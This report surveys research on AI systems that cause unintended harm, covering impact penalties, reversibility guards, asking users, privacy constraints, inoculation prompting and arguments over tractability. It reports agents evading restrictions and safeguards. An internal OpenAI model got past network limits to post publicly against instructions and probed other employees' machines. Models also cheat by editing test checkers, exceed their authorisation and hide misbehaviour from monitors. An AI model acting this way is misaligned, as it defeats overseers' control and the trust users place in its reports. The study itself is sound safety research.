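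The better baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, which removes both incentives. The comparison has to include later effects to catch delayed damage, and it assumes that doing nothing is harmless. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment causes a crash, so a driving system would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because a crash would spill it too.

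Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Their own method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes the robot for changes in its ability to pursue a set of other goals. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many goals, probably including the one its designer should have written. The penalty also applies to increases in ability, because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. The researchers generated the other goals at random, and as few as five prevented side effects in some tests. But the simplest version failed the off-switch test, where the benefit of disabling the switch came later. When the penalty's weight exceeded 1, the robot never finished its task.

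These results are now dated. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure requires comparing every pair of states, which they consider impractical beyond small grids. Even with enough computing power, the measure would treat permanently deleting a junk file as removing exactly as many options as permanently deleting the only copy of the passwords from the same folder. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but someone would still have to supply the missing values.

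### Blocking what cannot be undone

Later work on language-model agents mostly keeps one part of the idea, checking whether an action is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links the early penalties to guards that check each tool call before it runs.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a guard in *POLAR*. A person first records whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, the guard searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. The lowest step score becomes the score for the whole sequence, and the guard blocks the change if that score is below 0.8.

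The guard was tested with six small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, four of the six improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 18 combinations of model and type of business, only eight improved. The stronger models often got worse. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. This may be because a weak agent makes many bad bookings that the guard can block, while with a better agent the guard blocks actions that the customer wanted. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much damage the guard prevented.

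Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility. They count a call as fully reversible only if someone saved the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even a saved copy may not be enough, because when the researchers restored a whole file to undo an agent's edit, they also erased changes a colleague had made after the edit.

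They applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. The software would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A crude rule of asking before every change would have caused 1,895 interruptions, so the careful ratings did not reduce interruptions on harmless work. The ratings are also debatable. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, it was usually because he thought the action was harder to undo than its rating implied.

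Overman and Bayati (2026) also tested a version of the penalty itself on recent models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They adapted Turner and colleagues' formula so that it penalizes an action based on how much a panel of weaker models' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious alternative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a text adventure, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. On 300 coding tasks, the researchers secretly told a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent to plant security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. A strict setting cut the share of tasks in which a flawed solution got through from 55% to 5%, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 29% to 14.3%. In both tests, the system adjusted the penalty after learning whether each choice had been a violation, which is often unknown in real use.

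### Reading the stated goal as evidence

A designer can also leave the objective alone and change how the system interprets it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants that is reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

The invented loan figures from earlier illustrate this. Suppose the lender wrote "maximise profit" when credit files were the only data it had. Its model would have behaved in the same way whether or not the lender cared about privacy, so the wording is no evidence that it didn't care. Then phone records and shopping histories become available:

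| Data | Value if only profit matters | Value if privacy matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | 100 | 95 |
| Phone records | 104 | 64 |
| Purchases that reveal illness | 106 | 16 |

A system that takes its instructions literally picks the purchases, while one that considers both interpretations and plans for the worse one picks the credit file. If the second system averaged over the two interpretations instead, it would still pick the credit file unless it was about 89% sure that the lender did not care about privacy.

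In the formal version, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward rises exponentially with how well that reward would serve the designer's true goal in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the reward the designer wrote.

One test of this method used a simulated robot that had to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer had forgotten about lava, which covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. A robot that followed the reward exactly as written often drove into the lava. A robot that planned for the worst case among the goals the designer might have meant drove into it much less often, even when it had no sensor reading that specifically identified lava. The method did worse when the reward depended on a program that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because that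 program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. The method needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the true one, and the original version considered only goals that were weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true goal to take other forms but still needs a probability for each candidate. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method also relies on the stated reward in the training environment, so it offers little protection against a reward that is already wrong there, such as one that gives a vacuum cleaner credit for collecting the same dirt repeatedly.

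### Asking, and the cost of asking too often

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be a robot that asks its designer when it is unsure. A language model can do this in plain words. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 13.9% of runs when they consulted the user and 21.7% when they didn't. The agents asked the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

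The questions themselves may not cause the difference, since cautious models may both ask more and overreach less. Similar doubt applies to the low rates that Qu and colleagues credited to an ask-first harness. The ImpossibleBench experiment is better evidence because the researchers added the option of asking for human help, and GPT-5's cheating fell sharply.

Agents need to learn when to ask for clarification as well as what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to seek clarification either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to help. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. Training was less successful in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, where none of the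 trained models learned to ask when new tasks left it unclear which contact the user meant.

Asking the user more questions helps only up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn ordinary requests into database queries, and found that they often stopped asking questions while part of the request was still unclear. When the researchers made the agents ask ten questions, an average of 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were unimportant, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose better questions about software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

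Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put a price on each question:

1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model scores each question's readability out of 20 and its value out of 10. The penalty ranges from about 1 for a clear, necessary question up to 3 for a confusing and pointless one. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the total penalty by 36% to 73%, and the agents still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions.

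That trade-off seems good for a shopping assistant but would be bad for an agent about to delete a database, because in this experiment an agent that had used up its questions carried on without an answer. If the next action is destructive, an agent with no questions left should stop by default.

#### When approval becomes a habit

Asking for permission doesn't protect users who approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding tool accept 97% of its permission requests. To test whether users read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

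An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify making the check the default in place of manual approval. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also working on a practice project, and a developer with a live database might read the commands more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocks, which is the problem users would notice first. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

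A more encouraging figure in the same article is that users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval. They evidently read a question when it is worth reading, so asking them to approve a whole plan once may protect them better than asking them to approve fifty single commands.

*OverAct* (2026) found that seven models read more private information than a request strictly needed, especially when the request was vague. Its remedy is to have the agent itself review the access it is about to use and remove what it doesn't need. Most of the improvement came from the explicit removal step, and asking the agent to justify its access helped less.

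### Hard limits on data and decisions

A lender could instead forbid certain results outright. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's record can alter the output of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one contains your record. A computation M, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if

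P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set of outputs S, and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. An output that has a 20% chance without your record must then have a chance between 18.1% and 22.1% with it. An observer who sees the output therefore learns very little about whether you were in the data, let alone what your record contained. But ε adds up across computations, so ten of these on the same data have a combined ε of 1, which permits a factor of about 2.7.

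The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose the lender wants to know how many past borrowers with a certain pattern of pharmacy purchases defaulted. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1, and at an ε of 0.1 the standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about 14. To train a model, developers limit how much each record can contribute to an update and then add noise to the total.

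Differential privacy protects the past borrowers but does almost nothing for the next applicant. It hides individual records but is designed to preserve facts about groups, and a sensitive inference applies a fact about a group to one person. In the earlier example, people with the pharmacy pattern defaulted 3 percentage points more often because more of them were ill. Among 10,000 past borrowers with the pattern, that is 300 extra defaults, and noise of about 14 hardly changes that count. The model still learns that the pattern predicts default and marks down an applicant who shows it, even one who was never in the data.

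Applying the same guarantee to the applicant's own data would defeat the purpose of the lender's model, because no two applicants' chances of approval could then differ by more than a factor of 1.105, however different their finances.

*Demographic parity*, one of the simplest fairness constraints on decisions about applicants, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those 1,400 people. If the lender keeps the total at 1,400, parity requires 700 approvals in each group, so the lender must refuse 100 people who would have repaid and lend to 100 who won't. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and some of the new borrowers end up with debts they can't pay.

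How much accuracy a system loses depends heavily on the constraint. A perfect model could keep all its accuracy under a rule requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. The ban on using race and gender barely reduced accuracy on the lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited.

Both kinds of constraint work only on limits that someone has already identified. A lender that doesn't record illness can't check whether it treats ill applicants equally. Rules for agents have the same gap. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not mention submitting a form.

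### Changing what training teaches

*Correlated Proxies* tests a way to train a system on an imperfect reward while keeping it close to a *base policy*, a way of behaving that the developer already trusts. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a slip road, so a system that stays close to human driving won't reach the situations where the proxy fails.

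During training, the system maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there differ from those of the base policy. The theory sets λ in proportion to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 0.44, and at 0.5 it is 0.87, so a worse proxy needs a stronger penalty.

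The researchers could measure the true reward in each of their tests. (Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.)

| Test | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
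| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every case. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted base policy in the traffic and blood sugar tests, but only about 16% in the pandemic simulation, where a good response had to be very different from the base policy's. These figures are for the penalty strength that scored best in each test on the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have.

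Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on KL divergence, but Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail when a reward contains rare, extreme errors. The χ² version penalizes extreme departures far more heavily, although in the language-model test it was only a tiny improvement over the existing penalty, which scored 16.81. Comparing situations instead of individual actions made a larger difference. In the blood sugar simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost the same as the trusted one when compared action by action, but it left patients with dangerous blood sugar levels.

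#### Permission to cheat, during training only

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model with prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as passing the tests by any means, then removing that instruction before anyone uses the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model comes to associate cheating with an instruction that ordinary users never give, so training on a faulty reward has less effect on its normal behaviour. In the original experiments, the method reduced reward hacking, flattery of users and toxic language.

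*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models on arithmetic puzzles, where they can cheat by changing the file that checks the answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in nearly 100% of attempts when the training prompt included a line encouraging cheating. When the researchers removed the line, cheating almost disappeared.

This is a large effect, but the models had still learned to cheat, and something other than the original instruction might trigger the cheating. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Ward and colleagues found that statements resembling the training instruction can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite, so a user's firm warning against cheating could in principle lead to more of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common fixes can hide misbehaviour, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it. Some of the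 apparent benefit may also come from changing the prompt between training and testing, whatever the instruction says.

Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so it is no longer limited to small experiments. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of attempted cheating in the AI Security Institute's tests, but its training included too much else to attribute that result to this method.

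*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a related technique, which labels training examples by the quality of the evaluation behind them so that the model can learn how its behaviour should change under a better evaluation. It has had only two trials so far, both deliberately small.

### A long-running model with two sets of instructions

In mid-2026, OpenAI had to combine several remedies after trouble with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on the public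 site GitHub.

The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models facing the same conflict had abandoned the public submission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, the action became irreversible as soon as somebody read the post.

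A human employee would have known that the employer's instruction overrode the contest's. The limit was also explicit, so the model didn't need to guess an unstated wish. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Forgetting may partly explain why the model ignored the limit, but it doesn't explain why the model worked so hard to get around the restrictions.

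After this and similar incidents, the company suspended internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions and take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also added monitoring that can pause a session and alert the user. The company reports that improvement on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in real use.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It gives three examples:

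- The model started a second coding agent with a setting that skips permission checks, which the task didn't need.
- It noticed that a machine was missing, explored others belonging to the same user, and tried without success to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- When its commands kept hanging, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

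"Low severity" is generous for the last of these, which was harmless only because the command failed. OpenAI also published no rates, changed several things at once and did its own grading, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining contributed. Access resumed, and the company had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks before it published. But nine days before publication, its agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face during a test with some safeguards switched off. The set-up around a model clearly matters a lot, but the protection it gives disappears when someone turns it off. The more than 100-fold drop that OpenAI later measured under its normal product set-up also suggests that the set-up has a large effect.

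### Toy worlds and current models

The remedies with the clearest theory have mostly had the least realistic tests:

| Remedy | Evidence comes from | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | Simulated agents on small grids; text games and coding tasks with recent language models | Side effects; ethical violations; planted security flaws |
| Blocks on irreversible actions | Small and medium-sized models; recordings of an old Claude model | Completed tasks; interruptions |
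| Inverse reward design | A simulated robot | Trips into lava |
| Asking the user | Current models, mostly with simulated users | Task reward; unauthorised actions |
| Differential privacy | Mathematical proof | Influence of one person's record |
| Staying close to a base policy | Simulators and one language-model test | True reward |
| Inoculation prompting | Two small models; also in use at Anthropic | Cheating |
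| OpenAI's combined changes | One advanced internal model | Bad actions caught, without rates |

The results for current models are hard to compare because the tests measured different things. A guard that lowers an agent's task score might still be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster, but Kang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does. Zhang and colleagues' limits on questions preserve most of the reward, but their tests don't show how many unwanted actions the questions ruled out by those limits would have prevented.

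The simplest remedy is to state the limit, and it has some of the best controlled evidence on current models. The short reminder in CheatBench nearly ended GPT-6 Astra's cheating, but it had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users can also only write such a reminder for a limit they have thought of.

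## Why researchers judged the problem tractable, and the objections

A problem is tractable if we can expect more work on it to bring measurable progress, even if it can't be solved completely. Doctors, for example, have made heart attacks much less deadly without eliminating them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) measured tractability by asking researchers whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

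In 2015 and 2016, when almost none of the experiments on today's agents had been done, several researchers argued that work on unintended behaviour could make progress. Their judgement is weaker evidence than an experiment, and it is probably biased towards optimism, because people who publish a research programme have usually convinced themselves that it will work. But readers can check their reasons and compare their predictions with what has happened in the ten years since.

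### Three early arguments for starting work

Russell and colleagues wrote their 2015 research priorities to accompany an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements does nothing unwanted. Security means keeping out attackers, and control means being able to correct a system after it starts running.

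Russell and colleagues were optimistic partly because programmers had already built seL4, the core of an operating system, and checked it mathematically against a formal specification. They hoped that engineers could build AI systems from separate parts in a similar way, so that guarantees about the parts would add up to a guarantee about the whole. They used the word "tractable" for a different topic, designing systems that don't resist being switched off or modified, which they listed among their long-term priorities.

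Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay on long-term and short-term challenges distinguished ordinary engineering, which relies on trial and repair, from extraordinary engineering, which requires extraordinary care in advance. A lender that finds its model overcharges women and corrects it is doing ordinary engineering. This approach fails when the first serious mistake is permanent or when nobody notices the mistakes. Ordinary engineering can handle most of the failures in lending and office software. If an AI agent deletes a database, the owner may lose it permanently, but the agent's developer can still learn from the mistake.

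Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2016 accidents paper, in which Amodei and colleagues described their five problems as "ready for experimentation today". They proposed starting with small tests. In one, an agent would move a block through a room full of vases, with a new arrangement each time so that the agent couldn't memorise which objects to avoid. Fully solving reward hacking looked very difficult to them, but they thought their proposals might reduce it.

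The paper appealed even to people who had dismissed worries about superintelligence. Amodei said that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic, had praised it, and that people like Etzioni had largely objected to vagueness (Conn). A researcher could now write a paper on one of these problems.

Together, these writers gave four reasons to expect progress. Researchers could reproduce the failures in existing systems and measure whether a fix worked. Fixes would also make products more useful, and the lessons might carry over to stronger systems.

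### Reproducing one failure and preventing the next

In 2016 the claim that researchers could reproduce these failures was mostly a prediction. Amodei and colleagues admitted that the relatively simple systems of the day might not show these problems, or that developers could correct them without much harm. The failures are now easy to reproduce, since many leading models cheat in staged tests. Researchers can therefore test for a problem, find out which part of it a system has, change something and test again, as Amodei recommended in the interview.

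But fixing every known failure may not prevent the next one. Amodei and colleagues argued that many cases of reward hacking share a cause, in reply to the view that each is just one designer's mistake. For example, a designer might notice that the office is cleaner on days when the robot uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain. An advertising program that displays popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer show which adverts are useful. Both are cases of Goodhart's law. If failures share causes, a single method could prevent many of them.

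The evidence since then partly supports both sides. When Alibaba's team blocked certain commands, its agents tried others. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites research in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning encouraged it to hide its misbehaviour. On the other hand, the models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests also cheated least in CheatBench, which used different tasks. That result would be unlikely if their developers had only blocked a list of known tricks.

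Amodei and colleagues also proposed "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system to see whether an agent exploits them. CheatBench's planted answers work similarly. The 2016 paper warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and misbehave elsewhere, so the test would measure how well the agent detects tests.

### Measuring success without a complete specification

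Russell and colleagues themselves raised a basic objection to measuring success. A proof about an AI system shows that its behaviour meets certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Suppose engineers proved that a clean-up program never deletes anything outside a test folder if the folder contains only ordinary files. The proof wouldn't have helped the developer whose folder contained Windows junctions, because the assumption was false.

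The requirement can also be wrong. A lender might prove that its model never reads medical records, yet the model could still mark down applicants for their pharmacy purchases. Engineers can't prove that a requirement is the right one, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

Großmann adds limits from computer science. Checking whether an ordinary neural network has some non-trivial safety property on *every* possible input is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, no general method of checking this can exist. A finite number of tests can't certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs either.

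These are strong arguments against a general guarantee, but the problem can be tractable without one. The results describe worst cases, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. A developer could halve the rate at which its agent deletes the wrong files, and measure the improvement, without proving how the agent would behave in every possible folder.

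A system also does not need a complete specification to learn good behaviour. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a research fellow there, points out that machine learning systems already learn nuanced behaviour that nobody can specify precisely. For example, language models write tactful emails even though nobody has written a formula for one.

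Researchers still need some standard to measure against, and intentions are hard to pin down. Großmann warns that if nobody fixes the intention beforehand, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone judging only by consequences would have to conclude that the system had been misaligned all along.

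His remedy, borrowed from negligence law, is to judge an action by what people wanted and could have known at the time. Qu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues similarly set each task's limits before running their agents. But a limit set in advance can still be wrong, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the limits in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

A system might also hide what it does. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who denied doping for years. Großmann cites an experiment in which models exposed to descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests on those tests, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the tests.

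This objection is weaker for actions that leave a trace, because a tester can compare the files from before and after the agent acted, whatever the agent writes about its conduct. It is much stronger for inferences about sensitive traits, because a lending model can infer that an applicant is probably ill and use that in its decision without recording it anywhere.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing research on making advanced AI safe could produce a large body of agreeing results that are all wrong, even if no agent sabotages the work. Developers hope that agents will do much of this research, which might make the problem more tractable by supplying cheap labour. But some of the research is hard for anyone to check, and agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Human researchers share biases too, but they produce less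 research for others to check.

### Who benefits from a fix?

The commercial argument for tractability is that making a system safer can also make it easier to sell. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that asks about every object, for example, so developers have a commercial reason to build one that learns what its owner keeps. Russell and colleagues quoted a stronger version from Daniel Weld and Etzioni, who wrote that society would reject autonomous agents unless their makers had a credible way of making them safe. That prediction turned out to be wrong, as people have given agents access to live databases and home folders even as incidents have mounted.

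The argument is strongest when the customer suffers the harm. A coding agent that deletes its user's work is a bad product, and Replit changed its agent after Lemkin complained. The argument is much weaker when someone else suffers. In the hypothetical loan example, the lender gained from inferring illness and the applicants were harmed. Andrew Bird's agent harmed a gym member who wasn't the agent's customer.

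Critics concerned with present harms have their best case here. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real failures. Their example of unsafe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for reviewing drivers' behavior but rarely used it. US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

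Raji and Dobbe use Netflix as their example of side effects. The company had released customers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. American law protects video records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have compromised without that protection, since the contest had made its recommendations more accurate. A better objective function would not have changed that incentive.

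The cases are persuasive about incentives, but they don't show that technique is unimportant. Raji and Dobbe also discuss a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot. Investigators found that monitoring how the driver handled the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged, and a better way to check attention is an engineering fix. IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million, also had a technical weakness. When a breakthrough drug won approval on evidence that included only four lung cancer patients, doctors rewrote their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. A few cases for each of three chosen problems also can't show how often incentives are the main cause.

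The two kinds of cause can also combine. Finding the pricing errors that Coots and colleagues reported required a technical audit, but whether anyone corrects them depends on the law and the lender's incentives.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) more broadly criticises most AI safety research as "solutionist" because it treats safety as a problem to solve once, when in practice safety takes continual management and repair by whole organisations. This is a good objection to anyone who promises a final solution, but the problem can still be tractable because maintenance can also get measurably better.

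Despite their disagreements, the two camps share several concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers mostly with risks from future capabilities, but both covered problems with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

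Some safety researchers now treat incentives as part of the technical problem. Gleave (2025) argued in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that safety techniques must work so well that they give developers a competitive advantage, because leading developers now operate in several countries and the world is only as safe as the least safe model. A technique that makes systems ask questions less often but at better moments might meet that standard. One that stops them from making profitable inferences about borrowers' health probably won't, unless a law makes those inferences expensive.

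### From today's systems to stronger ones

Amodei hoped that work on current systems would "shed light on" the longer-term problems. He thought the scenarios that worried philosophers such as Nick Bostrom were mostly the same problems in a much more powerful system.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superhuman AI, were less hopeful. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique that could make a powerful system safe afterwards, however it had been built, and that its builders would need to work with safety in mind from the beginning. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) adds that the risks from extraordinarily capable systems look harder and more complex than today's and will need more lead time.

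If they are right, a decade of success with office agents could leave people unprepared for a system whose first failure is irreversible. As in Steinhardt's distinction, trial and repair works only if people survive the failure and can still correct it. But MIRI also saw a case for studying current methods. A talk about its machine learning project, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, took it as plausible that future general systems would share many qualities with present ones.

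So far, ideas have carried over better than methods, as happened with the early impact penalties. Failures can also change from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's long-running model forced through a public submission that earlier models had abandoned.

MIRI's view has since hardened, and according to Großmann, it called in 2026 for a halt to all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann objects that this treats alignment as a problem with a permanent solution, while he expects it to need constant work as AI and society change each other. Their dispute matters less for the failures in this report, which already occur in products people use. A method that stops agents from deleting databases is useful even if no current method will ever work on a superintelligence.

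### What researchers say when asked

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most relevant survey between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Of the 53 who took part, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both.

That near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers mainly invited people who had published on the listed areas, and participants rated only the areas they knew, about five each on average. Most people who have spent years on a subject will think $10 million would help it. One in ten of those invited agreed to take part, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

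Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents, the area closest to over-eager actions, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Nine people rated it, more than rated any other area in the top five. Eight areas scored high on importance but not on tractability. Some involved heavy security engineering, and the rest involved understanding a model's internal workings, such as extracting the knowledge stored in it. The participants evidently expected monitoring agents' behavior to be easier than understanding its causes.

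The survey defined importance by the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability scores don't depend on that threshold, but the importance scores are of little use for judging ordinary failures, such as a deleted folder or an unfair loan refusal, which fall far below it.

A poll of AI researchers in general would have the opposite weakness, because many of them don't know the subject. *Expert Survey* asked specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, only 9% of whom worked in AI safety. Just 47% of participants knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", and most had not come across basic terms such as scalable oversight. The safety researchers knew less about some of the harder concepts in machine learning. It is hard to find people who know enough to judge this work and have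 no stake in it.

### The predictions, ten years on

The early writers were better at predicting failures than remedies:

| Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking will become more common as agents and their surroundings grow more complex (Amodei and colleagues) | It is common in tests, but some of the most capable models cheat least |
| Harmful side effects will multiply in complex surroundings (Amodei and colleagues) | Mostly right. Agents exceeded the necessary scope far more often on shared infrastructure than on simple project tasks |
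| Very capable, general systems will manipulate their reward signals (Russell and colleagues) | It happened early. Models well short of superintelligence have tampered with timers and tests |
| Designers will need systems that learn what people value, because nobody can write it all down (Russell and colleagues) | Developers now train models on human preferences and written principles, though these are proxies too |
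| Penalties that work in toy worlds can move on to real environments (Amodei and colleagues) | Mostly wrong so far. Later guards kept the idea of reversibility but few of the original methods |

In 2016 Amodei was "pretty optimistic" that a cleaning robot could learn what to throw away, although he saw that some cases would be subtle, such as discarding yesterday's concert ticket but keeping tomorrow's. A current language model would have little trouble with the ticket. Today's agents more often fail by acting on a guess or by working around a limit they have already read.

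A later research agenda is a fair sign of how far the field had got by 2021. That year Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both co-written the 2016 paper, helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It lists four problems "ready for research": making systems robust, monitoring them, steering them and reducing the hazards of using them. Side effects and reward hacking no longer had their own headings. The field had better categories and larger models to study, but its leading researchers were still asking people to start work on the main problems.

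Progress in preventing failures also has to outpace growth in use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenue from the leading models had grown by more than 400% in a year. If use grew as fast as revenue, developers would have had to cut the failure rate by more than 80% that year to keep the number of failures from rising.
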